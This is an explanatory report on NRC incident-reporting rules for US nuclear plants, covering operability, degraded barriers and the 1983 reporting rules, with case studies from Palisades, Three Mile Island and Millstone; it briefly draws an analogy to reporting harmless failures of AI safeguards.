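# How US nuclear plants report degraded safety conditions, and what this suggests for AI safeguards

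## Safety barriers and the reports a plant must make

A company licensed to run a nuclear power plant in the United States (the licensee) must tell the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when it discovers a serious weakness in the structures and equipment that prevent or contain accidents. This duty holds even if the weakness released no radioactivity and hurt nobody. It applies to 95 operating reactors, according to *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026). Under Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the licensee must telephone the NRC within hours (10 CFR 50.72) and submit a written report within 60 days (10 CFR 50.73). Both rules took roughly their present form in 1983, partly in response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

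### Barriers and redundancy

Splitting uranium atoms produces intensely radioactive fragments called fission products, and most of nuclear safety consists of keeping them inside the plant. There are three principal safety barriers. The fuel cladding is the sealed metal tube around each stack of fuel pellets. The reactor coolant pressure boundary consists of the reactor vessel and the pipes that hold the hot, pressurised cooling water. The containment is the leak-tight structure around both. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare also counts the fuel pellet as a barrier, because it retains most of the solid fission products, while the cladding also holds the gases. Most fission products that get past the cladding dissolve in the coolant or settle on cold pipe surfaces.

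One barrier can leak without releasing radioactive material from the plant, and the operators may not know how badly it is damaged. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013), the agency's handbook on what to report, describes a reactor in which metal debris, apparently left over from a repair, rubbed pinholes in the fuel cladding. Chemical readings suggested that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed in the first few months of operation. Inspections after the end-of-cycle shutdown found about 300 failed rods in 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies.

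Engineers call this layering defence in depth. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* describes independent and redundant layers that compensate for human and mechanical failures, so that safety never depends on one layer alone. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, traces the idea to the trenches of the First World War. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, described it for reactors in a 1957 report on major accidents. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, acknowledge that people have not always defined or used the term consistently.

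The same principle applies to equipment. A safety function is a job the plant must be able to do to prevent or limit an accident, such as shutting the reactor down or removing heat. Plants commonly have two or more sets of equipment, called trains, for each function. Under the single failure criterion, the plant must still be able to perform the function after any one component fails. One working train is enough to handle an accident, but plant licences require every train to work. According to an NRC letter to reactor operators, the standard limits in those licences preserve the single failure criterion by requiring all the redundant components to be in working order.

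All this backup makes a plant harder to judge from outside. Unused standby equipment looks much the same whether it works or not, and a plant generates just as much electricity when one of its two trains has failed.

### What the licence demands, and what "inoperable" means

Every piece of safety equipment has a design basis, which consists of the functions it must perform and the limiting values its engineers designed it to meet. Some of those values come from calculations of a hypothetical accident. For example, a backup diesel generator must work during and after an earthquake of a specified size.

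The technical specifications, attached to the operating licence, turn the safety analysis into limits for daily operation. In an example from an NRC training text, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications set the same limit. For equipment, the most important entries are the limiting conditions for operation, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* defines as the lowest capability or performance of equipment that safe operation requires. If a plant falls below one, the licensee must shut the reactor down or follow whatever remedy the specifications permit.

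This usually sets a deadline. One plant in the NRC's handbook lost one of its two offsite power sources. Under its specifications, it had 72 hours to restore the source or start shutting down, then 6 hours to reach hot standby and another 30 to reach cold shutdown. The specifications also require surveillance tests, which periodically check that idle equipment would still work.

Equipment that cannot perform its specified safety function is inoperable. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), guidance for the agency's inspectors, the test covers everything the equipment depends on, including its power supply, cooling water and instruments. Even in doubtful cases, equipment must be classed as either operable or inoperable. A senior reactor operator on the shift decides, and needs only "reasonable assurance", not certainty. But the operator has to assume that the accident the equipment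 is meant to handle will happen.

That assumption can produce odd-looking results. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2009* (2009), a daily list of calls from licensees, includes one from the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. During an inspection, staff noticed that a pipe in the high-pressure emergency cooling system was touching a support clamp, where the design called for half an inch of clearance. The pump had not failed, but the licensee could no longer be sure that the pipe support would hold in an earthquake. It therefore declared the whole system inoperable with the reactor at full power, which started a 14-day limit. It also switched the system to a different water source and told the NRC that the system remained available.

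"Degraded" is a lower threshold. An NRC (2019) inspection procedure applies the word to any condition that reduces equipment's qualification or functional capability. A diesel generator whose bearing runs hotter than it used to may be degraded and still operable. The licensee makes that judgement first, so the company that would have to file a report is also the first to decide whether there is anything to report. An inspector who wants to challenge the judgement needs credible technical evidence.

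### An open containment at Palisades

On 14 September 1979 Consumers Power Company, which owned the Palisades plant in Michigan, told the NRC that workers preparing a leak test had found two valves locked open that should have been locked shut. The valves were on a 3-inch pipe that bypassed the containment's main 48-inch purge valve. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-26, Breach of Containment Integrity* (1979), they may have been open since April 1978, when staff tested the filters on that line. The plant ran at power for most of the roughly 17 months between that test and the report.

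The open valves did not affect public health, because they mattered only in an accident. If an accident had damaged fuel and spilled coolant inside the building, radioactive material could have escaped through the pipe. The designers meant operators to use the pipe to vent hydrogen through filters about 30 days after an accident, once pressure and radioactivity had fallen. They did not design the parts beyond the valves for the pressure surge at the start of an accident. Closing the valves by hand at that point would have been extremely hazardous because of radiation near the pipe.

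The cause was inadequate paperwork. The procedure for the filter test did not specify clearly enough whether to leave the valves open or closed, and the checklist staff used before each startup from cold shutdown did not include them. Either valve would have sealed the pipe if a worker had left the other open by mistake, but the same poor procedure led to both being left open.

### Accidents, events and conditions

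In an accident, barriers or safety functions fail, and the core is damaged or radioactivity is released. Far more often, something goes wrong but the operators or automatic systems stop it before it becomes an accident. A degraded condition, as at Palisades, is a state of the plant that can exist without any such event, and people discover it by inspecting, testing or recalculating something. When it estimates risk, the NRC makes a similar distinction between initiating events, such as a reactor trip or a loss of offsite power, and cases in which equipment was degraded or unavailable but no initiating event occurred.

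The notification list for 24 April 2009 has a good example of each. The event was at North Anna in Virginia, where staff noticed a strong odour in a cable vault, opened a circuit breaker cabinet and found a six-inch flame. They put it out with a carbon dioxide extinguisher, and the reactor stayed at full power.

The Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania reported a degraded safety barrier even though no accident had occurred. During a refuelling shutdown, workers on a scheduled visual examination of the steel containment liner saw blistered paint and rust. They cleaned the spot and found a hole through the plate, about 1 inch by 3/8 inch. The licensee telephoned the NRC the same afternoon and classed the hole as a serious degradation of a principal safety barrier, although the technical specifications did not require an operable containment at that stage of the shutdown. Three Mile Island Alert's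 *Hole in Containment Liner Could Indicate Other Problems*, an advocacy group's account, traces the rust to a small piece of wet wood in the concrete that had been touching the back of the liner since construction. NRC inspectors who followed up the report recorded no findings of significance and no violations (NRC, 2009).

A plant may have to report a design flaw even when no equipment has worn out or broken. The NRC's handbook gives a hypothetical example in which a design review finds that a loss of outside power could also cut off the compressed air to certain valves. The valves would fail open, too much water would flow to the steam generators, and the motor-driven pumps supplying it could overload and trip. The pumps are therefore inoperable and, under the handbook's interpretation, have been for longer than the specifications allow, so the licensee must send the NRC a written report.

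The official vocabulary somewhat blurs the distinction between events and conditions. The hole at Beaver Valley has an event number, an event date and an event time of 10:15 in the morning, which is roughly when the workers finished cleaning, although the rust did not form at any one moment. The regulations are more precise and in several places use the phrase "event or condition".

### Where the information goes

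A problem at a plant can enter one or more of three channels.

| Channel | What goes into it | Timing | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event notification, by telephone (10 CFR 50.72) | Emergencies, and other events and conditions on a set list | Within hours | The NRC Operations Center and NRC duty officers; the public, through a list on the NRC website |
| Licensee event report, or LER, in writing (10 CFR 50.73) | Events and conditions on an overlapping list, with causes and remedies | Within 60 days of discovery | NRC staff, other plants and the public |
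| Corrective action program, the plant's internal record | Problems in general, including many that the licensee need not report | As staff find them | The plant's own staff; NRC inspectors, who may audit it |

The telephone call lets the NRC respond while an event may still be under way, and the written licensee event report (LER) is for learning from it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, an LER must give the cause of each failure where the licensee knows it, how the failure was discovered, and any earlier similar events at the plant. It must also assess what other equipment could have done the same job, which is often the most informative part when the failure was harmless. The narrative must be clear to an engineer who knows nuclear plants in general but not this one. NRC staff use both kinds of report to look for trends, faults that several plants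 might share, and precursors, which are events or conditions that raised the calculated chance of core damage above a set threshold.

Informal contact with the NRC does not satisfy the reporting rules. According to the handbook, some licensee staff have wrongly believed that they need not report a problem they had already discussed with an NRC inspector, or one that the inspector had found. A catch-all rule, 10 CFR 50.9, covers information with significant implications for public health and safety that no other rule covers. The NRC has warned that a licensee cannot avoid this rule by never deciding that anything is significant.

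### What harmless failures are worth to a regulator

The central question is what a regulator gains from reports of conditions that did no harm, and what burden the reporting creates. The question also applies to AI, because developers' safeguards, such as misuse filters and protections for a model's weights, can fail without anyone getting hurt.

Palisades shows the benefit fairly clearly. Less than two months after the company's call, the NRC sent a description of the open valves to every holder of a reactor operating licence or construction permit, so that each could check its own plant for the same mistake. If the rules had required a report only after a release of radioactivity, the other plants would have received no warning.

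The effort that reporting takes is harder to measure. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 LERs for 2024, or fewer than two per reactor. The NRC's analysts set aside 141 of them (85%) at the first screening for precursors and examined the other 24. This suggests that the typical report describes something with little effect on the risk of core damage, though the screening serves only one of the NRC's reasons for collecting the reports. Somebody still has to investigate each event, write the report and read it, and the NRC itself cautions that reporting should not interfere with running the plant safely.

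Reporting can also expose a licensee to punishment. According to an NRC chronology, the agency proposed a $450,000 civil penalty for Palisades in November 1979. In the NRC's summary of its objections, Consumers Power disputed the potential consequences of an accident and argued that a fine served no remedial purpose because it had reported the violations "voluntarily and timely" and corrected them promptly. The company also argued that the evidence had to show a violation conclusively, a standard the NRC rejected. The two sides settled in June 1981 for $225,000. The company was arguing in its own interest, but its concern was fair. If the workers at Palisades had shut the valves and said nothing, the NRC might never have found out, and a large fine gives staff at other plants a reason to conceal violations.

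## From Three Mile Island to the 1983 reporting rules

In the 1970s the NRC received reports of failures that had done no harm, but it had no reliable way of learning from them. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made much the same mistake that later destroyed the reactor core at Three Mile Island. Several engineers and officials saw the danger, but none of their warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident there in March 1979.

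### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

In an oral account in NRC records that appears to describe the Davis-Besse event, a valve closed in the feedwater supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. One steam generator started to boil dry. A protection system then shut the main steam and feedwater valves. With nowhere for the heat to go, pressure in the reactor coolant rose until a relief valve opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand and the pressure fell, but the relief valve stayed open.

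That valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the coolant pressure. Coolant was escaping, and emergency pumps called high pressure injection were there to replace it. The operators interfered with the pumps, apparently because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. A high level normally means the whole system is full, but when the leak is at the top of the tank, the level there can rise while the reactor loses water. Davis-Besse avoided serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9% power and, about 20 minutes after the first valve stuck, the staff closed a block valve that sealed off the leak.

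The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, later found out who had understood this event and what they did about it. Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had supplied the reactors at both plants. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers urged the company to give operators clear instructions about the pumps, but none followed. He thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. An NRC official had pointed out the likelihood of this operator error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, independently analysed the misleading water level and sent his report to B&W in April 1978. B&W took nine months to reply and never told its customers about his concern.

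An NRC inspector also tried to raise the matter in 1978. After about five months without result, he used the agency's "open-door policy" to go directly to two of its commissioners, who met him one week before the accident and thought his complaint deserved a closer look.

Relief valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at B&W plants, and B&W had not informed its customers. One had stuck at Three Mile Island's second reactor a year before the accident. The operating company, Metropolitan Edison, responded by installing an indicator light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

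Early on 28 March 1979, the valve stuck open again and the light misled the operators. They saw the pressurizer level rising and cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, and the Kemeny Commission expected a negligible effect on anyone's physical health. It also concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency cooling pumps running.

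### Why the warnings went nowhere

Congress and the NRC ran their own investigations, including one led for the NRC by an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin. The NRC's inspection office concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island accepted that operator error had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but thought this explained little. The operators had not realised that they were losing coolant, so they did not think those procedures applied, and the procedures were also confusing. It was more useful to ask why nobody had passed on the lessons of Davis-Besse.

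Part of the answer is how the NRC described the event. An agency publication covered Davis-Besse under the heading "valve malfunction" and left out the operators' interference with the pumps, which was more important than the valve. A reader at another plant would have learned only that a valve had stuck.

Even a good description might not have reached the right person at Three Mile Island. Technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports from other plants, and nobody had taught them how. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person. The training department's reviewer often took several more months to get to them, and the department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

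The NRC handled LERs no better. Its inspection office made little effort to review them systematically and relied on staff to remember earlier events and notice when several plants shared a problem. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC in 1978 for having no systematic way to look for such problems, and the NRC had not fixed this by the time of the accident. The reports from Three Mile Island's second reactor also repeatedly omitted information, analysed failures inadequately and proposed inadequate remedies.

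The commissioners noticed two incentives that worked against good reporting. One was financial, because a safety problem could lead to stricter rules, and the licensee and its supplier might not know which of them would have to pay. Both therefore had reason not to look too closely. The other came from the NRC's practice of sorting equipment into "safety-related" and everything else. Neither the relief valve nor the block valve behind it counted as safety-related, in each case because the other valve was there. Metropolitan Edison did not require its staff to report or track problems in equipment outside the safety-related class, because the NRC did not require it.

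The Kemeny Commission recommended a programme to assess operating experience systematically and find patterns in abnormal events, with clear instructions to licensees on what to report. It wanted substantial penalties for companies that failed to report new safety information. It also told the industry to set up its own system for gathering and sharing experience.

Its diagnosis is persuasive, although the important memos are easier to identify in hindsight. In 1978 the warnings about Davis-Besse were a few documents within what the commissioners called an enormous amount of information. A duty to send in more reports would have added to that amount. The agency also needed better reports and people whose job was to read them.

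### Replacing the old reports

Before 1984, a plant's duty to send written reports came from its own technical specifications. These typically defined two kinds of "reportable occurrences". The more urgent kind required prompt notification followed by a written report, and the other required only a written report within 30 days. An NRC regulatory guide described both kinds but was not binding.

Under this arrangement, differences in wording could make the same problem reportable at one plant and not at another. The NRC said it was writing a new rule because a single set of requirements was needed. Technical specifications also cover many individual pieces of equipment, so a report could concern one failed part whose backup was working. When the NRC defended the new rule's cost, it argued that some of the extra work would be offset because less significant events would no longer need reports.

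The NRC's first plan was much more ambitious. Licensees already sent equipment reliability data to a voluntary scheme, the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System, but participation was low and a committee ran it badly. In January 1980 the NRC proposed making the scheme compulsory. It received 44 letters in response, most of them opposing the proposal. That December it decided to merge the reliability data and the licensee event reports (LERs) into one compulsory system.

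In June 1981 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had set up after the accident, took over the voluntary scheme and promised to check each company's participation when it audited plants. The NRC then dropped the merger. In the notice that added 10 CFR 50.73 to the Code of Federal Regulations, it wrote that it was relaxing the reporting requirements because it expected companies to cooperate with INPO, and that it might have to make another rule if they did not. The public reports would therefore concentrate on significant events, while routine data on failed pumps and valves stayed in an industry system. This division was sensible, but it left the NRC dependent on a voluntary scheme for information it had wanted to make compulsory two years earlier.

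By then the agency had an office for studying the reports it received, the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data (AEOD). The Kemeny Commission had found this function missing. AEOD also helped decide what the NRC would collect. The NRC's commissioners approved the final rule on 30 June 1983, and two weeks later AEOD's director sent it for printing, with the head of one of his branches as the contact for questions (Heltemes, 1983, *Federal Register Notice Publication*).

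The NRC had also been slow to understand the accident. It had people on site within hours but took about two days to understand how badly the core was damaged. In 1980 it adopted its first immediate notification rule, 10 CFR 50.72, which covered reports by telephone. It revised that rule alongside the new one on written reports, partly to remove overlaps and inconsistencies between them. Several companies said the changes to the telephone rule should have another round of public comment, but the NRC disagreed because it considered them clarifications.

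### What the 1983 rule collected

The written report rule took effect on 1 January 1984. The NRC wanted it to support engineering studies of unusual events, analysis of trends, and the search for accident precursors. When the NRC chose the criteria, it judged an event's significance by its potential consequences. A licensee therefore had to report a qualifying event regardless of the reactor's power level or how minor the component that started it was. For the same reason, the rule had no general criterion for human error. An operator's mistake was reportable if it produced one of the listed results.

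The table compares the 1983 criteria with those in the Code of Federal Regulations in force in July 2026. Many of the differences date from amendments in 2000.

| Reportable from 1984 | In the current text |
|---|---|
| A completed shutdown that the technical specifications required, anything they prohibited, or an authorised departure from them | Kept, with exceptions for administrative requirements, some late tests, and prohibitions that had ended before staff found the problem |
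| Serious degradation of the plant or its principal safety barriers; an unanalyzed condition that significantly compromised safety; a condition outside the design basis; a condition that the plant's procedures did not cover | Serious degradation and unanalyzed conditions remain, with some rewording; the design-basis and procedures items are gone |
| A natural or other external hazard that threatened the plant or significantly hampered its staff | Unchanged |
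| Unplanned operation of any engineered safety feature, including the system that shuts down the reactor | Limited to a list of named systems, with exceptions for some false signals |
| An event or condition that "alone could have prevented" a safety function | Kept without the word "alone" |
| A single cause that disabled independent trains | Unchanged, with a further criterion for a single cause that could have prevented a safety function in different systems |
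| A radioactive release above 2 times set concentration limits, averaged over an hour | 20 times the limits, under a later version of the table of limits |
| A fire, toxic gas, radioactive release or other internal hazard that threatened the plant or significantly hampered its staff | Unchanged |

The first criterion shows how the rule treats problems that staff discover late. If a plant fixed a fault before its specifications required a shutdown, the shutdown criterion did not apply. But if a prohibited condition had lasted longer than the specifications allowed, the licensee had to report it, even if nobody knew about it at the time and workers corrected it as soon as they found it. An open containment like the one at Palisades is a clear example.

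Engineered safety features are systems that limit the consequences of an accident, such as emergency cooling. The NRC said it wanted to know whenever one started up because the equipment should work when the plant needs it, and the plant should not need it often. Plants did not have to report a planned test or a manual reactor trip that was part of the normal shutdown procedure, but they did have to report an automatic trip during the same shutdown, because it meant that something had gone wrong.

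The industry fought this criterion hardest. Companies already telephoned the NRC about reactor trips and listed them in monthly reports. Many agreed that the agency should study the trips but saw no need for an LER each time. INPO counted the trips in one month and estimated that the rule would require 55 reports a month, or 660 a year. At 100 hours each, that came to about 32 person-years of work. The NRC kept the criterion, arguing that plants already had to investigate trips internally, so writing up the results should take much less than 100 hours, and that frequent demands on safety equipment were significant in themselves.

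A general radiation rule already required reports of radioactive releases above ten times the applicable limits. The NRC set the threshold for power reactors at only twice the limits, explaining that it based this on how badly a plant's controls must have broken down to allow such a release, not on the release's effect on the public. A small and probably harmless release thus became reportable as evidence about the controls, for the same reason that a corroded barrier or a failed pump is reportable.

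The rule also dropped some reporting requirements. Under the safety function criterion, a licensee did not need to report the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was available. The NRC removed sabotage and threats of violence because a security rule already covered them. The draft had required a report whenever a release of radioactivity inside the plant made people leave a room. Companies pointed out that minor spills and disturbed dust did this fairly often, so the NRC narrowed the requirement to releases that significantly hampered staff in their safety duties, such as one that forced them to evacuate the main control room.

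Licensees must use judgement to apply these criteria. For example, they must report a major forest fire that clearly threatens the plant, but not a brush fire at the edge of the site that firefighters control quickly. Several companies asked the NRC to state in the rule that it would also use judgement in enforcement. The agency declined, but acknowledged in the notice that there was a "reasonable range of interpretation" and that it would need to be flexible. It also encouraged licensees to report events that met none of the criteria.

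### What a report had to explain

An LER opens with a short abstract so that people searching the database can find relevant events. The narrative that follows gives dates and times, the state of the plant before the event, what was already out of service, and how each component failed. It must also identify each failed component's manufacturer and model, and estimate how long any disabled safety train was unavailable after staff discovered the failure.

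The 1983 rules differed most clearly from the Davis-Besse write-up in how they treated people. The NRC wanted licensees to describe the event from the operator's point of view, including what the operator had misunderstood. For each human error, the licensee had to say whether someone had misread the state of the plant or made a mistake in carrying out a procedure. It also had to say whether the action broke an approved procedure, followed a procedure that was wrong, or was not covered by a procedure. The report also had to include heat, noise or any other unusual workplace condition that had contributed directly to the error.

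In explaining the required assessment of safety consequences, the NRC gave the example of an event at 15% power that could equally have happened at 100%. If the consequences at full power would have been considerably worse, the licensee had to assess and report those as well. The B&W engineer had made the same argument about Davis-Besse, where the reactor was at 9% power. Under the 1983 rule, that argument would have belonged in a public document, because the manual reactor trip alone would have made the event reportable.

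The report also had to describe planned corrective actions, including any that would make similar events less likely. The requirement to mention earlier similar events was weaker, because it covered only the plant's own history. The nine stuck relief valves were spread across B&W's customers, and a company reporting one would have had no duty to mention those at other plants, so someone at the NRC would still have had to connect them.

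This helps explain why the NRC insisted that each LER label systems and components with codes from a common industry standard. Many companies called the requirement a significant burden and preferred the codes from the voluntary reliability scheme. The NRC replied that it needed common labels to compare reports from different plants, and that the voluntary scheme had only 39 component types, too few to describe what a part was for. It thought a simple conversion table would be enough.

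Companies also complained about having to explain what failed components did, since the NRC already had that information in its files. The agency narrowed the requirement but kept the principle that readers, and the public in particular, should be able to understand an event without consulting other documents. The proposal would also have let NRC staff ask a licensee for a full engineering evaluation of an especially significant event. After objections, the final rule allowed them only to request additional information in writing.

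### The dispute over cost

Of the 47 letters on the proposed rule, 30 discussed its overall merits or the work it would involve. Five commenters predicted a large increase in work, with estimates that included 100 extra person-years across the industry, a tripling of the current effort, and $100,000 plus two person-years per plant each year. Four expected a small increase, one expected a minimal effect, and two thought the number of reports would fall significantly. The NRC concluded that the new rule would be no more burdensome than the old requirements.

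That conclusion may have been right, but the agency seems to have been late in preparing the analysis to support it. In his July memo, Heltemes wrote that the agency had not yet prepared a regulatory analysis. In the notice printed later that month, the agency announced that it had one, covering the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

The companies did win on the deadline. The NRC considered 15 or 30 days and chose 30. Many of the companies had wanted at least 30, and one estimated that a shorter deadline would add about 40 person-years of work annually for operating plants.

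The deadline has since doubled, and the current rule generally covers only events that occurred within three years of their discovery. For some false activations of safety equipment, a licensee may telephone instead of writing. The required contents of a written report have changed little since 1983. Licensees still use the component codes from the 1983 standard, and their reports must still be legible enough for "micrographic processing" (microfilming). If the reactor was shut down at the time of the event, the safety assessment must now also cover the equipment available to keep it safely shut down, remove heat, contain radioactivity and limit the consequences of an accident.

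The section on human error has shrunk the most. The detailed questions about misunderstandings, procedures and working conditions are gone, along with the explicit requirement to describe operator actions that affected the course of the event. The Code of Federal Regulations now requires the causes and circumstances of each "human performance related root cause". A licensee reporting something like the 1977 event could plausibly call the valve the root cause and treat the operators' handling of the pumps as secondary. The licensee would still have to give a complete narrative and list the safety systems that started, so the mistake should still appear in the report.

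## Immediate telephone notifications to the NRC

Plants often have to notify the NRC of an event before anyone there knows what caused the problem. The first version of the telephone rule, 10 CFR 50.72, listed 12 types of significant event and allowed one hour to report any of them, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, which supports a draft rule that would drop six of today's notifications. The NRC wanted to decide quickly whether the public faced a threat, and thought this depended heavily on how fast licensees reported events. Later amendments separated emergencies from other events and extended some of the deadlines to four or eight hours.

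### Which events, and how soon

The table gives the deadlines in force in July 2026, from *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Separate rules cover cyber attacks.

| Deadline | What the licensee must report |
|---|---|
| Immediately after telling state or local authorities, and within 1 hour | The declaration of an emergency |
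| 1 hour | A departure from the technical specifications to protect the public in an emergency |
| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require; a genuine signal that sent emergency cooling water into the reactor coolant system, or should have; an unplanned trip of a reactor that was sustaining a chain reaction; a health, safety or environmental matter about which the licensee plans a news release or tells another government agency |
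| 8 hours | Serious degradation of the plant or its principal safety barriers; an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety; the unplanned start of certain safety systems on a genuine signal; an event or condition that, when discovered, could have prevented a safety function; the transport of a radioactively contaminated person to an outside medical facility; a major loss of the ability to assess an emergency, respond off site or communicate |

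A licensee has at most eight hours to report a seriously degraded barrier, such as the rusted containment liner at Beaver Valley, while even a routine reactor trip must be reported within four. The NRC set the deadlines according to both an event's significance and the need for prompt action by the agency, and there may be little it can do about a rusted liner in the first few hours. The limit for a degraded barrier drops to one hour if the damage meets the plant's criteria for an emergency, and to four if it forces the plant to start shutting down under its technical specifications.

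One event can meet several reporting criteria. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 18, 2025* (2025) describes a trip at a Minnesota plant. The licensee cited the four-hour criterion for the trip and an eight-hour criterion because containment isolation valves had closed.

The telephone list also differs from the list for written reports. In an example from the NRC handbook, a battery charger failed at a plant running at full power. The technical specifications allowed two hours to fix it. The staff ran out of time and began to reduce power, but finished the repair while the reactor was still at 96% power. The licensee had to telephone the NRC because a required shutdown had started, but it did not have to file an LER for the shutdown because the plant never completed it. Conversely, a flood that threatens the plant requires an LER, but it requires a call only if it leads to an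 emergency or meets another telephone criterion.

### When the clock starts

The deadlines run from when the event occurs, which is easy to identify for a reactor trip. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 15, 2026* (2026), one reactor's protection system at the Millstone plant in Connecticut activated at 03:41 on 11 June, and the licensee called the NRC at 05:24.

Rust that has been spreading for years has no such starting time, so for hidden problems the NRC handbook generally starts the clock when someone first notices the problem. If a technician sees it and an engineer reviews it later, the clock starts when the technician sees it. But the NRC also accepts that a licensee may need to evaluate a condition before it can tell whether a report is due. The evaluation should proceed at a pace that suits the condition's safety significance. This allowance is reasonable,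 but a licensee that is slow to decide could use it to justify the delay.

A plant can also discover a danger after it has passed. On 10 October 2024, the Davis-Besse plant telephoned the NRC about a weakness in switches on its emergency diesel generators. Staff had concluded at 10:45 that morning that a fire or a burst pipe might have caused electrical faults that disabled the generators on both trains. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 10, 2024* (2024), the plant had replaced the switches with a different design in January 2022, but it still reported an unanalyzed condition within an hour of reaching that conclusion. The three-year limit on old events applies to calls as well as LERs, so the plant would not have had to call if staff had reached the same conclusion a few months later.

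### The call and the first hours

Every plant has dedicated telephones for the Emergency Notification System in its control room and emergency centres. A headquarters operations officer answers calls at the NRC Operations Center. If the system is down, the licensee may use an ordinary telephone line, but a fax alone does not satisfy the rule.

The caller must identify the emergency class or say whether the event falls under the one-, four- or eight-hour paragraph. The officer will ask what happened, what caused it, what state the reactor is in and what might happen to it soon. An NRC worksheet lists the usual questions so that staff can prepare. The answers may be incomplete, and the NRC does not treat its extra questions as legal reporting requirements, but it expects the caller to understand the event and avoid local jargon.

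These questions can produce useful information. A reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland tripped on the same morning as the Davis-Besse call. In its prepared statement, the licensee blamed a fault in the turbine generator and reported that the plant's systems had responded normally. According to the entry in the NRC list, the officer also learned that all the control rods had gone fully into the reactor and that the licensee suspected the exciter, which supplies the generator's magnetic field.

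The NRC then has to judge for itself whether the reactor is safe and likely to stay that way. The operations officer informs a duty officer in the relevant NRC region and can brief senior managers or start a wider response. For a declared emergency, that response can include activating the Operations Center and a regional response centre, alerting other federal agencies, and giving the licensee technical analysis and logistical help. The NRC also checks the protective measures that the licensee recommends to state and local authorities. The licensee continues to run the plant and, in all but the lowest of the four emergency classes, must activate a data link to the NRC within an hour.

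After the first call, while the event continues, the licensee must immediately report any worsening, the results of new assessments, and whether its countermeasures are working. It must keep a telephone line open if the NRC asks. It must also report any plant behaviour that it does not understand. This last duty seems well suited to an accident as confusing as Three Mile Island, but operators who have misread their instruments may wrongly think they understand the plant.

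The NRC keeps recordings of the calls for a month and publishes a written entry for each event on its website. An entry gives the times of the event and the call, the reporting criterion, the reactor's power before and after the event, and the licensee's description. The list also includes radiation incidents that don't involve reactors. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 15, 2024* (2024) has five entries, two of which concern reactors. The other three came from state agencies and include the loss of two exit signs containing tritium, a radioactive gas.

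### Secondary containment at Millstone in 2024

At noon on 21 August 2024, staff at Millstone discovered that Unit 3's secondary containment boundary was inoperable. Secondary containment is an outer enclosure around the main containment. In an accident, fans would draw air from the space between them through filters, so that radioactive material leaking from the main containment would not go straight outside. The system works only if the outer boundary is reasonably airtight.

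The licensee called the NRC at 19:30, half an hour before the eight-hour deadline. It cited the criterion for conditions that could have prevented a safety function, and listed the functions as controlling the release of radioactive material and mitigating an accident. It did not cite the criterion for a seriously degraded barrier, which has the same deadline.

According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2024* (2024), staff found the problem while maintenance on the system was in progress. The reactor stayed at full power, and the licensee was trying to restore the boundary within the time its technical specifications allowed. The licensee reported no effect on public health and had told the NRC's resident inspector, the state, and local towns. The entry leaves out what the maintenance was, why the boundary was inoperable, and for how long. The NRC last updated the entry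 on the day of the call, so it does not show when the licensee fixed the problem.

This was probably enough for the purpose of the call. The NRC knew that the reactor was running normally, that one of its protections against a release was unavailable, and that the licensee had a limited time to restore it. An explanation would ordinarily come in the LER, which in this case would have been due by 20 October. The notification did not mention the unit's earlier problems. Unit 3 had lost the same safety function on 1 October 2020, and the operating company, Dominion Energy, submitted its written report, *Licensee Event Report 2020-005-00* (2020), seven weeks later. In 2022 NRC inspectors recorded a violation because the licensee had failed to correct degraded dampers in the unit's system for collecting leaks.

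Seven weeks after the August call, the boundary became inoperable again. At 09:02 on 10 October, staff found that the latch on one of its hatches did not work. They repaired it by 11:15 and declared the boundary operable at noon. This time the licensee decided it did not need to report the problem immediately. After a further review, it reversed that decision and called on 13 November, 34 days after finding the fault. It acknowledged that the report "should have been made on 10/10/2024 and is late."

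The review found that the exemption for single failed components did not apply, because the boundary is a single-train system with no backup, and a bad latch on one hatch could disable the whole function. The quick repair did not matter, because the function was unavailable when staff discovered the problem. The first decision is hard to excuse, since the licensee had reported the same boundary on the same unit under the same criterion that summer.

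The November call came too late to help the NRC respond, but it corrected the public record. The entry appeared in the list for 15 November, and the NRC now also shows it in the list for 10 October, the date of the event. The October list did not originally mention the latch.

### Calling first and retracting later

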